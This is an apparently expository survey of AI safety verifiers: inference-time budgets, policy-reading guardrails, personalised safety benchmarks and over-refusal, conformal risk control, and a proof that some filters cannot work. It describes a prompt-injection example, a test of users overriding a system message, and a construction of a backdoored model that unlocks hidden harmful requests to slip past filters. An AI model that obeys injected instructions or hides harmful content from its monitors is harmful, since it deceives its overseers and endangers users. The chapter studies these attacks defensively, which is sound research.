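Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply a limit while the generator is still writing. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget. A learned cost model charges for harmful text as it appears, and the remaining budget is

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d,$$

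where $d$ is the starting budget, $c_t$ is the cost of the latest token and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Ji and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, which makes later costs count slightly less. Ignoring the discount, an answer that starts with a budget of 10 and incurs costs of 4, 3 and 4 ends at −1, so it has gone over.

InferenceGuard generates 128 or more possible continuations of 32 tokens each, then extends the most promising quarter. A continuation that exhausts the safety budget gets a large fixed penalty in place of its ordinary score. An optional critic model uses the generator's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget. If the system finds no safe continuation, it tries again, avoiding at each position the tokens that the failed attempts used there.

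The theorem behind this system is about answers being "almost surely safe", which means that an answer stays within the cost budget with probability one. This is stricter than a limit on average cost. If four answers in five have a cost of 2 and the fifth has a cost of 40, the average is 9.6, which satisfies an average limit of 10 even though 20% of answers go far over it.

The proof uses the theoretical version's infinite penalty for going over budget. Any strategy with a positive probability of going over has an infinite expected cost, so if the best strategy has a finite expected cost, it goes over with probability zero. The theorem assumes that this cost is finite, which amounts to assuming that some strategy never exceeds the budget. If every answer the generator could give to a request would exceed the budget, the theorem does not apply, which is the earlier problem of having no permitted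 draft.

The results for Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, show how differently a weighted sum and a budget behave:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Answers within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% |
| Best of 500 by weighted sum ($\lambda=5$) | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% |
| Best of 500 with the budget | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% |

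The weighted sum had the lowest average cost in this table, yet nearly half of its answers went over budget. Ji and colleagues explain that it is too cautious with answers that are already safe. It rewards making a harmless answer milder as much as bringing a harmful one within budget. Applying the budget to 500 finished answers did better but still failed on about a third of requests, probably because none of the 500 was within budget. Steering the answer block by block found safe answers more often.

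On Beaver-7B-v3, a safety-trained model of the same size, InferenceGuard with the critic kept 100% of answers within budget. The theorem describes an ideal strategy, so the lower figure for Alpaca doesn't contradict it. The real system samples a limited number of continuations, and its critic can be wrong. After its last round of attempts, it keeps its current candidates even if none of them is safe.

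The generator matters too. About 76% of Beaver's answers were within budget before any steering, compared with 29% of Alpaca's, so the search had many more safe continuations to choose from with Beaver.

A bigger caveat is that the theorem and the percentages both concern the learned cost. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to steer the answers and to score them, so 100% means that every answer was within budget according to that model. If the model misses some kind of harm, neither the search nor the test will account for it. Useless text can also have a low cost. When ARGS, another steering method, used the cost model to choose Beaver's tokens, 98.4% of answers were within budget, but the average reward fell from 5.83 to 0.01 and the printed examples are barely grammatical.

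The argument for the budget also relies on costs never being negative, so that no part of an answer can restore budget that an earlier part used up. But the cost model produces negative scores, as the averages in the table show. If the tracker used them unchanged, a long harmless passage could offset a later harmful one.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard with a general reward model. A developer could substitute a personal one without changing the algorithm, but Ji and colleagues didn't test this. They also left jailbreaks to future work. On Alpaca, InferenceGuard takes 71 seconds per answer, compared with 1.1 seconds without it.

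### Guardrails that read a customer's policy

A cost model applies the one standard it learned in training, which is awkward for a company whose customers have different rules. One customer might forbid fares above $2,000, and another might allow business class on flights over eight hours.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a written policy and some content as input and return a classification with their reasoning. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy. A conventional classifier learns the rule indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule requires retraining it.

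The verifier still learns from experts how to apply policies in general. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it rewarded for matching human experts' judgments about whether content broke a given policy. The travel company supplies only its policy text, without example verdicts, so vague wording leads directly to errors. "No unreasonable fares," for example, gives the model very little basis for judging a fare.

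OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from a test in which the models applied several policies to each input at once:

| Model | Inputs classified correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before this training | 32.5% |

These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, because an input counts as wrong if the model makes a mistake on any policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. The scores also don't separate harmful content that the model allowed from harmless content that it flagged. F1 combines these two kinds of error into one measure. Both model sizes scored 82.9% on F1 on a public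 set of moderation examples from 2022, and they scored 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every item is slow and takes a lot of compute. For its own products, OpenAI first runs small classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should examine. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The written reasoning can also misstate the policy, so it is an unreliable record of why the model rejected an itinerary.

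A guardrail model that scores well on average may still fail on a particular customer's rules. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guardrail models against policies from different domains and found that models tend to do better in some domains than in others. A travel company, for example, would therefore need to test a guardrail on its own policy before relying on it.

### When an answer is safe for one person and harmful to another

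Sometimes the written rule is the same for everyone, but the right verdict depends on who is asking. For example, telling someone what dose of a sleeping drug is dangerous may help one person store it safely but help another attempt suicide.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark of such cases. It has 157 user profiles, which describe medical conditions or criminal records, and 1,507 requests that could be dangerous for a user with the given profile but not for most people. The model receives the profile with the request and should refuse. Another 429 requests come with a harmless profile, and the model should help with those.

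The 18 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, refused an average of 18.6% of the dangerous requests and 18.4% of the harmless ones. The two sets may contain different mixes of requests, but the profile seems to have had little effect on most of these models' refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of the dangerous requests, though it also refused 30.5% of the harmless ones.

Llama Guard, a family of models that Meta trained to detect harmful content, did worse than almost all the general models. Its three versions caught 4.4% to 5.8% of dangerous requests and practically none of the shopping requests, such as a pregnant user's order for beer. This makes sense, since an order for beer contains no generally harmful content.

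Some models did better when asked to first write guidelines on what to avoid for this user and then answer using them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate on dangerous requests rose to 83.5%, and it became slightly more helpful on harmless ones. But the average over 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and four models got worse. *PSG-Agent* (2025) turns a similar idea into a separate guardrail. One component builds a profile from the user's request and chat history. Another gives the request a risk score from 0 to 100, writes safety criteria for this user, and decides whether to allow the request, allow it with safeguards, refuse it and offer an alternative, or refuse it outright.

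Refusing isn't always the safest response. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored how carefully models answered. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios about matters such as health, money and relationships, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. In one, a user described in the profile as 23 and anxious asks whether to leave a partner of five years. Six models answered with and without the profiles. GPT-4o was given the profile in both cases and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

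Access to the profile raised the average score from 2.8 to 4.0. Part of this increase is close to automatic, because a third of the score rewards tailoring the answer to the user, and a model can't tailor an answer to somebody it knows nothing about. Another third rewards empathy. The result is good evidence that context improves answers, but it doesn't tell us how many harmful answers the context prevented. (GPT-4o also wrote the synthetic questions and was one of the six models, although its scores did correlate at 0.92 with human ratings on a sample of 350.)

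Users won't normally volunteer ten facts about themselves. Wu and colleagues therefore built RAISE, which asks for the most useful facts first and answers only once it estimates that it has enough information. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised scores by up to 31.6%. Asking the stranded traveller why she has to be home tonight might lead to a third draft that satisfies both verifiers, such as a direct booking from a nearby airport.

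### Who should set the limits

U-SafeBench also illustrates the case for letting people decide for themselves. For example, it scores refusal as the correct response when a user with depression asks for margarita ingredients, or when a user with an arson conviction asks how to start a fire quickly. But people with depression can legally buy alcohol, and the second user may be going camping. Many users would reasonably object to an assistant that used their medical history to overrule them.

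The assistant may also be wrong about that history. In and colleagues assume the system already knows the user's profile, and suggest it could otherwise infer one from past chats. Suppose 1% of users have some condition, and the system flags 90% of them but also 5% of everyone else. Only about 15% of the flagged users would have the condition, so most of the extra refusals would affect people the rule wasn't meant for.

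OpenAI argues for a different kind of flexibility, in which "the developer always decides what policy to use". Vinay Rao of ROOST, an organisation that helped to test gpt-oss-safeguard, also praised a design that lets organisations use their own definitions of harm. This moves control from the model's maker to its customers, because customers such as a game forum and a review site have different problems. End users gain no control unless the customer passes some on to them.

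*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) argues instead for limits that no user can change. It accepts that personalised models bring benefits, but proposes governing them through three tiers of restrictions and requirements. National and international rules set the outer bounds, organisations set narrower ones, and users adapt the model within those limits.

Harm to other people is the best reason for such limits. A traveller can accept a risk to her own sleep, but she can't consent on behalf of the victims of a fraud. Users can also easily abuse personal control if the system believes whatever they say about themselves. The harmless profile in U-SafeBench describes a healthy adult man with no criminal record, and any user could claim to fit it. When the danger is to the user, the people who most need a protection may be the ones who turn it off. Wu and colleagues cite cases in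 which people killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

It seems reasonable, then, to keep the limits that protect other people fixed and to give users much more control over risks to themselves, except in emergencies such as suicidal intent. Users could make any limit stricter but loosen it only up to the organisation's ceiling. For example, the traveller can rule out fares above $1,000 but can't raise the company's $2,000 limit. A single ceiling would frustrate people who legitimately need a higher one, such as toxicologists, so an organisation might set a cautious default and let verified professionals go further. Anthropic does something like this when it requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos.

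Even a fixed limit can fail if the verifier reads it alongside text that the user controls. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to put system instructions above user instructions. In one test, the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say it anyway. The larger version resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the models they were built from. OpenAI ran this test in chat, which isn't the intended use, but the result is still a good reason to keep a user's wishes out of the safety verifier's instructions. A separate preference verifier can then rank only the drafts that the safety verifier has accepted. A user could still try to get instructions for the safety verifier into a draft.

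## Setting a verifier's threshold to cap the rate of harmful answers

In the last section, the travel assistant blocked drafts with an estimated risk above 0.05. That limit guarantees little by itself, because a learned verifier's scores can be very inaccurate. Conformal risk control instead uses labelled examples to choose the threshold. The developer sets a target rate of harm, and the method finds the most permissive threshold that passes a statistical test.

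### Choosing the threshold

The method needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the developer held back from training. Say the travel manager labels 999 drafts as harmful or harmless. The developer counts how many of the harmful ones each possible threshold would accept, and picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{harmful drafts accepted}+1}{n+1}\le a,$$

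where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $a$ is the target. With 999 examples and a 1% target, at most nine harmful drafts may pass, since $(9+1)/1000$ is exactly 1%. With fewer than 99 examples, even a threshold that accepts no harmful drafts fails the test, so the system has to block everything.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proved that the next draft then has at most a 1% chance of being both harmful and accepted. To see why, suppose the developer already knew the new draft's label and chose a threshold that accepts at most ten harmful drafts out of 1,000, counting the new one. If the new draft is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it has at most a 1% chance of being one of those ten. In practice the developer doesn't know the new label, so the +1 in the formula counts the new draft as harmful and accepted, which can only make the threshold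 stricter.

This argument holds even for a verifier that gives random scores, but if a tenth of all drafts were harmful, such a verifier would have to block about 90% of drafts, harmful or not, to meet the target.

The proof requires that a stricter threshold never causes more harm. This holds if the system blocks rejected drafts, but it can fail if the system resamples. At a loose threshold, a mediocre but harmless draft might pass. At a stricter one, the system discards that draft and may send a harmful replacement that the verifier scores too highly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the requirement fails, the rule can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to a more general property, stability, which the rule has automatically when stricter thresholds never cause more harm. *Conformal Risk Control under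 Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which counts a request as harmful at a given threshold if it would end in harm at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but the system may have to block many more good drafts.

### What the guarantee covers

The 1% is a share of all drafts, including the ones the system blocks. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 drafts are harmful, and the verifier accepts ten of those and 190 harmless ones. Those ten harmful drafts make up 1% of all drafts, 10% of harmful drafts and 5% of released answers. All three rates are reasonable to limit, and the systems below don't all limit the same one.

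It is easy to confuse the share of proposed actions that are harmful and get carried out with the share of carried-out actions that are harmful. *CORA* (2026) uses the rule to decide which taps and swipes an AI agent may carry out on somebody's phone. Feng, Du and colleagues write that a 1% target keeps harmful actions to 1% of the actions the agent takes on its own. But their formula limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, so if the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposals, up to 5% of the actions it takes could be harmful.

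The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A developer has just one, which may contain unusually few of the harmful drafts that fool the verifier. If the verifier's scores never tie and harmful drafts are common enough for the limit to matter, about 46% of developers who follow the rule with 999 examples will have a true rate above 1%, and about 7% will have a rate above 1.5%.

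A stricter variant guarantees that the true rate is below the target with a chosen confidence over the calibration data, for example 95%. This is closer to the PAC guarantees for learning a verifier from a fixed set of examples. At a 1% target, only four of the 999 examples can be harmful drafts that pass, instead of nine, and certifying any threshold requires at least 299 examples.

Both versions limit the average rate of harmful answers over new cases drawn from the same source as the calibration cases, not the rate for any particular prompt. If the verifier always fails on visa questions and these are 0.5% of requests, the average can stay below 1% while everyone who asks about a visa gets a harmful answer. The guarantee no longer holds if the company starts serving different customers, if the generator changes its drafts in response to the verifier's rejections, or if an attacker searches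 for requests that fool the verifier.

Developers can correct for some changes if they know about them. Feng and colleagues suggest giving calibration examples from an app more weight if the app makes up a larger share of real use than of the calibration data. This helps when the mix of apps changes, but not when an app itself becomes riskier. They also tested their system on 150 harmful phone tasks that they had deliberately kept separate from the calibration data, so the guarantee didn't apply. The harm rate was 4.4%, slightly above the 3.6% for AutoGLM, an unguarded agent, although the system correctly decided whether to intervene on 80% of tasks, compared with 44% for AutoGLM.

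### Too few labels for one person

The smallest limit anyone can certify with $n$ examples is $1/(n+1)$. A traveller who labels ten itineraries can get a limit of 9.1% at best, and one who labels three can get only 25%. For a 5% limit, she has to label at least 19, and with exactly 19 the threshold must reject every one she would refuse. She can't reuse the labels that trained her verifier. Since personalised verifiers often have only a handful of choices from each user, most couldn't support a useful certificate.

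Pooling labels from many travellers solves the shortage of labels, but the resulting certificate covers only the average error rate across the group. If the verifier wrongly accepts 20% of itineraries for one traveller in 20 and none for everybody else, the average is 1%. A certificate for that average would be correct, but it wouldn't protect the travellers with the 20% error rate.

To limit accepted answers that are very dangerous to one in a million, the developer needs at least 999,999 labelled examples, none of them a harmful answer that the verifier accepts. Conformal risk control therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare catastrophes.

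### Rewriting an answer claim by claim

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a system that repairs answers while the generator writes them. The system splits the text into claims, in practice stretches that end at a full stop or a line break. After each claim, an off-the-shelf guardrail model estimates the probability that the text so far is safe and the probability of each kind of harm. If the probability of "safe" doesn't exceed that of the most likely harm by a set margin, the system deletes the claim and the generator writes another. With a margin of 0.5, for example, the system would delete a claim that the guardrail rates 70% safe and 30% violent. If the generator gets stuck, the system adds noise to the generator's stored internal state to help it produce different text.

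To certify a margin, the developer runs the system on a set of calibration prompts and averages the guardrail's risk scores for the finished answers. A statistical bound then limits the average risk on new prompts with a chosen level of confidence. For example, an average score of 5% over 200 prompts gives an upper limit of about 8.6% with 90% confidence. The proof covers only the average risk, although the theorem is worded as if it limited the risk for each prompt. A developer who tries several margins must require higher confidence for each, because otherwise one might pass by luck.

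Kang and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3.1 models with two sets of harmful requests, to which they added text optimised to break the models' safeguards. With a target of 10%, the average risk stayed below 10% for every margin they tried, and wider margins gave lower risk. The system also had lower risk than picking the safest of ten finished answers, and it took about seven seconds per request, while that method took more than 40. Storing the guardrail's intermediate results cut the system's time to under five seconds.

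These results are good by the guardrail's own standard. "Risk" here means one minus the guardrail's probability that the answer is safe, so the same model steers the answers and scores them, as with InferenceGuard. If every answer contained a subtle scam that the guardrail rated 98% safe, the average risk would be 2%, and the system would easily pass.

Without the added noise, Kang and colleagues' method doesn't always produce the same mix of answers as discarding whole rejected answers and starting again, although they claim it does. For example, a generator might start with opening A or opening B equally often, with 90% of continuations acceptable after A and 10% after B. Starting again produces nine accepted answers with A for every one with B. The claim-by-claim method keeps the opening and rewrites only what follows, so it produces equal numbers. It therefore finishes more answers from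 openings that usually go wrong, and if the guardrail makes mistakes, a larger share of the continuations it accepts after those openings will be bad.

### Certifying a judge that gives no score

Some verifiers return a decision without a score, which leaves no threshold to adjust. This can happen when a company asks a hosted language model to answer only BLOCK or ALLOW and the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities behind the answer. The company can still change the model's instructions. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) searches for instructions that let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping missed attacks below a target share of all attacks, rather than of all requests. This limit holds with 90% confidence over the calibration data.

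CPS, the simpler method, uses training data to write 20 versions of the instructions. It then tests each version on held-out attacks and calculates an upper limit on that version's true miss rate. Of the versions with a limit below the target, it picks the one that allows the most harmless requests.

Testing 20 versions makes certification harder, because each added version is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Deepset, a small set of direct attacks, had 149 attacks for certification. With a 10% target, a single version could miss up to nine of them and still pass. When 20 versions are tested, each can miss at most five, or 3.4%.

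CPS also can't help if all 20 versions are too lax. A second method, CRISP, therefore uses the test results to write better versions. In each of 20 rounds, a language model loosens the best certified version and tightens the most promising uncertified one. Because the rounds reuse the same held-back attacks, the search could tailor the instructions to them. To prevent this, CRISP estimates the miss rate from training data and uses the held-back attacks mainly to check that estimate. If the check fails, the search receives only a rounded figure, and it must stop once failed checks have used up a fixed allowance.

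The main test used prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page for the model to read. A hotel's website, for instance, might contain hidden text telling the travel assistant to forward the user's passport scan. On fresh examples from a benchmark called BIPIA, the two methods did as follows:

| Judge | Target for missed attacks | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless text allowed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless text allowed |
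|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | None certified | None certified | 1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | None certified | None certified | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Every certified version met its target. Across BIPIA and Deepset, CRISP certified a version in all 12 settings and CPS in eight. But CRISP can be needlessly strict. With GPT-4o-mini and a 10% target, it blocked 42% of harmless text, while CPS blocked 16%.

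Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA. With a 20% target, CRISP certified a version in 49 of them, and all 49 met the target on fresh examples. Their miss rate averaged 9%, less than half the permitted rate, so the method was cautious.

The targets are still loose for a safety rule. Jawad and colleagues checked a model's answers for leaked system instructions and for disclosed personal data, but they report results for these checks only at a 30% target.

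The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying. Jawad and colleagues let a simulated attacker reword each of 30 attacks up to 100 times. Against CRISP's 10% version with GPT-4o-mini as judge, at most two of the 30 attacks (7%) ever succeeded, compared with 80% against instructions from an ordinary prompt optimiser. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

### When certification blocks nearly everything

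A certificate may be possible only if the system refuses most requests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum share of answers that a system has to withhold. His target $a$ limits the share of bad answers among those released. If a share $\mu$ of all drafts is bad and $\mu$ is above the target, the system must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-a}{1-a}.$$

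The formula describes a perfect verifier, which withholds only bad drafts. If 28 of 100 drafts are bad and the target is 10%, it has to withhold 20 of the bad ones, leaving 80 answers, eight of them bad. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong about 80% of the time on average, so even a perfect verifier would have to withhold 78% of answers to meet a 10% target.

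Real verifiers have to withhold more, because they also reject good answers. Kotte tried six open-weight models on eight datasets with up to six ways of scoring confidence, and with targets of up to 20%. The best statistical test certified only 80 of the 716 resulting combinations, and only eight of those 80 were among the 628 combinations whose errors varied more from one answer to the next. The easiest task was extracting fields into a structured format, with an average error of about 3% before any filtering. Raising the target to 40% helped, but the test still certified at most 28% of the combinations for any of the harder kinds of task.

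The certificates that Kotte did obtain were reliable. In the main run, none of the 80 certified combinations exceeded its target on test data. But when he calibrated a system on one dataset and used it on another, it exceeded a 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Between 40% and 84% of drafts were wrong on the new datasets, so the old threshold let far too many wrong drafts through.

Even when the threshold was adjusted during use, the rate of harmful answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A different monitor had no violations because it withheld any answer it couldn't certify, but it needs the correct verdict on every answer, including those it withholds. Kotte proves that if a system receives verdicts only on the answers it releases, no method that ever releases an answer can guarantee the target under arbitrary changes. A travel assistant normally has this limitation, since travellers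 never see the itineraries it blocked.

Kotte's tasks were information extraction, question answering and classification, where models often make mistakes. Harmful answers in ordinary traffic are much rarer than those mistakes, so the minimum he derives will often be zero for a safety rule. The minimum matters more for a service that attracts many abusive requests, or for a traveller with unusual tastes who would reject most itineraries a general model writes.

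### Who labelled the harm

All these certificates assume that the calibration labels are correct. This is reasonable for the BIPIA tests because the benchmark records which documents contain an injected instruction. Two annotators also checked the machine-generated part of the data on leaked system instructions. In C-SafeGen, no person labels the calibration answers, so the certificate limits how often the guardrail flags answers that it has already helped to choose.

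If a language model supplies the labels, the certificate limits disagreement with those labels but doesn't cover harmful drafts that the model mislabels as harmless. Suppose the certified rate is 1% and the model also labels 2% of drafts harmless when they are harmful. The true rate of accepted harm could then be as high as 3%, and will probably be close to that if the verifier was trained on the same model's labels, since both are likely to miss the same drafts.

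A developer can check for this by having people review 299 randomly chosen drafts that the model called harmless. If they find no harm, the overlooked share is below 1% with 95% confidence. Adding this 1% to the certified 1% limits the rate of harmful answers, as judged by people, to about 2%. The check works only if the reviewers can recognise the harm, which is easier for a $2,400 fare than for a flaw in a chemistry protocol.

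The user is the right person to supply the labels for personal preferences, but if she changes her mind, the certificate still applies only to her old preferences.

### Exact bounds for rules a program can check

Stronger guarantees are possible when a program can check the rule exactly. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on how often a model will follow a rule when it answers a single prompt. It explores the possible answers token by token, starting with the most probable, and drops any partial answer that already breaks the rule. If finished answers that follow the rule account for 60% of the probability and dropped ones for 25%, the model will follow the rule between 60% and 75% of the time. These bounds hold with certainty and don't require a calibration set.

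Suresh and colleagues used this method to test whether 12 open models would reveal email addresses from a known leaked set. For 66 of 100 prompts, they proved that at least 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers would reveal one. The method needs the model's full token probabilities, and the answers in the safety tests were at most 48 tokens long. It measures a model's behaviour but does not block any answers.

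It couldn't replace a learned verifier for a rule such as "don't help with fraud", because no program can check that exactly. In their toxicity test, Suresh and colleagues defined a violation as a score above 0.5 from Detoxify, a learned classifier. The bounds on that score are exact, but they carry over any mistakes Detoxify makes about what is toxic.

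## A proof that some harmful answers cannot be filtered

A company that forbids help with fraud has to rely on a learned verifier and hope that enough training examples will make it accurate. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no amount of training data will make the verifier accurate, assuming that a well-known kind of cryptographic puzzle is secure.

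The proof concerns a company that puts filters around a model it didn't build. The company doesn't trust the model, which gives harmful answers to some requests. A filter can learn from data and from trying requests on the model, but it has no access to the model's weights or activations. It also has to accept nearly all innocent requests, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

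For a filter on answers, the proof also assumes that some standard determines which answers are harmful, and that the filter can't consult this standard when it judges a new answer. The filter may still have learned from labelled examples. Ball and colleagues suggest thinking of the standard as the world itself, where harm appears only after somebody acts on the answer.

### Requests that look the same to a filter

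Suppose a coin toss decides whether a filter receives an innocent request or a disguised harmful one. A filter that guesses which one it received is right half the time. The two kinds of request are computationally indistinguishable if no filter within a given computing limit does noticeably better than guessing. They can still differ in ways that somebody with unlimited time could find.

This ties the filter's two kinds of error together. Let $c$ be the share of innocent requests that it rejects and $s$ the share of disguised ones that it accepts. If no filter within the limit can make its two acceptance rates differ by more than $\delta$, then

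$$s \ge 1-c-\delta.$$

With $c=2\%$ and $\delta=0.1\%$, the filter accepts at least 97.9% of the disguised requests. To stop half of them, it would have to reject about half of the innocent ones. More training can't help, because the bound applies to every filter within the limit.

### Time-lock puzzles

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996, as its disguise. The sender can lock a message quickly, but everyone else needs a long calculation to unlock it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares such a puzzle to a box that nobody can open until a set time has passed.

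The calculation repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number $n$. With $n=77$ and a starting value of 2, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. After 100 squarings, the result is 9.

The sender has a shortcut because she knows that 77 is 7 times 11. A hundred squarings of 2 give 2 with the exponent $2^{100}$, and she can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, which is 16. She then computes $2^{16}$ in four squarings, and its remainder after division by 77 is again 9. Real puzzles use an $n$ with hundreds of digits, so that nobody else can find its two factors.

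### The result for requests

A language model makes random choices as it writes, so the same prompt can lead to different text. A locked message that looks random to the filter can replace those choices, and the filter can't distinguish the resulting text from ordinary text. The proof uses this to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking one. It also constructs a model that recovers the hidden request, unlocks it and answers it.

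Ball and colleagues prove that, for any model and any source of innocent requests that vary enough, there exist a modified model and a source of disguised harmful requests with three properties. First, the modified model answers each disguised request almost exactly as the original would answer the plain harmful one. Second, it treats innocent requests as the original does, with rare exceptions, so ordinary testing would probably not expose the modification. Third, a filter much faster than the model can do only slightly better than chance at telling disguised requests from innocent ones.

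"Much faster" means taking well under $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $t$ is roughly the number of steps the model takes per token and $\varepsilon$ is some constant between 0 and 1. The theorem gives no value for $\varepsilon$, and the cut-off depends heavily on it. If the model takes a trillion steps and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the cut-off is a million steps. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, it is about 63 billion, or 6% of the model's steps. Anthropic's first classifiers added about 24% to the compute for each answer, so it isn't clear that the theorem covers them.

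The variety premise is also hard to satisfy. A puzzle with an $n$ of 2,048 bits takes up at least about 4,000 bits. If each word of a request reflects eight bits of random choice, the request has to be about 500 words long to hold the puzzle. A pasted document could be that long, but a request like "find me a flight to Sydney" is far too short.

In the formal version, the length of the hidden message grows only with the logarithm of the key size, so the message may be just a few dozen bits long. The modified model compares it with a built-in set of harmful requests.

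This theorem alone doesn't show that filtering fails when a system also checks answers. The modified model responds to the hidden request in plain text, so if that request was for a nerve agent recipe, a filter on the answer could still detect the recipe.

### The result for answers

The second theorem covers filters on answers. Ball and colleagues prove that for any model and any standard of harm, there are a second model and a second standard for which filtering fails. The two standards agree on almost all of the original model's ordinary answers. The second model's answers are harmful by the second standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them from ordinary ones.

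"Efficient" is a much weaker restriction here than in the first theorem. The filter can run for longer than the model, as long as it can't break the cryptography. The result still holds for such a filter because locking a message is quick even when unlocking it is practically impossible. The second model hides a locked message in its answer, and the second standard classifies the answer by the content of that message.

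| | Filter on requests | Filter on answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof constructs | A model and a source of disguised requests | A model and a standard of harm |
| What unlocks the hidden message | The model | The standard of harm |
| Filters that fail | Those much faster than the model | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model |
| What has to vary enough | Innocent requests | The model's ordinary answers |

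The main version of the theorem covers even messages that nobody can unlock, because it treats the standard as a fact about the world that doesn't have to be computed. It is unclear who such a message could harm. Ball and colleagues also mention a version with an easier puzzle, which rules out only filters that spend much less time than whoever solves it. This seems the more realistic threat, since a filter might have one second to check an answer, while a criminal can spend a week, or about 600,000 seconds, extracting what it contains.

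The assistant must also have enough possible answers to encode a hidden message. If it can only choose among 20 approved itineraries, each answer conveys at most 4.3 bits, far too few for a puzzle.

Filters could also rewrite requests instead of rejecting them. In the basic construction, changing a few words would probably destroy the hidden message. Ball and colleagues therefore use watermarks, which are hidden marks in generated text, to prove that if some watermark survives a certain kind of edit, a hidden request can survive it too. No watermark provably survives every edit, so more thorough rewriting might still remove the hidden request.

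### How secure the assumption is

When the conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) appeared, nobody had proved that the repeated-squaring puzzle is secure. That version cites decades of practical experience as evidence that it is. But anyone who can factor $n$ gets the sender's shortcut, so a fast factoring method would break the puzzle, and a sufficiently large quantum computer would make fast factoring possible.

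Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from Learning With Errors, a lattice problem that may be hard even for quantum computers. The 2025 paper's proof of the theorem for requests needs a time-lock puzzle that looks random, so the paper left open whether any time-lock puzzle would work. According to Ball and colleagues, converting a puzzle into a random-looking one is easy if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions. Their detailed construction still uses repeated squaring.

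So the theorem remains conditional in late 2026. Attacks on both factoring and lattice problems can improve quickly, and the confidence expressed at publication may not last.

Filters would still have limits if the puzzle were broken. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result for requests assumes only that one-way functions exist, and it covers every efficient filter, including those slower than the model. If the secret is used only once, disguising a single request requires no unproven assumption. Both results require a model that actively cooperates with a particular attacker.

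### A model built to fail

No ordinary developer would build a model that searches its users' wording for locked messages. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform for programs that hold digital money, in which an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case.

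This is a reasonable warning against complacency, but one famous case can't show how often such weaknesses become real problems. The Ethereum flaw was also a mistake in code written in good faith, while someone would have to build a trap into this model deliberately. The theorem is most worrying for a company that downloads a model from a supplier it has no reason to trust.

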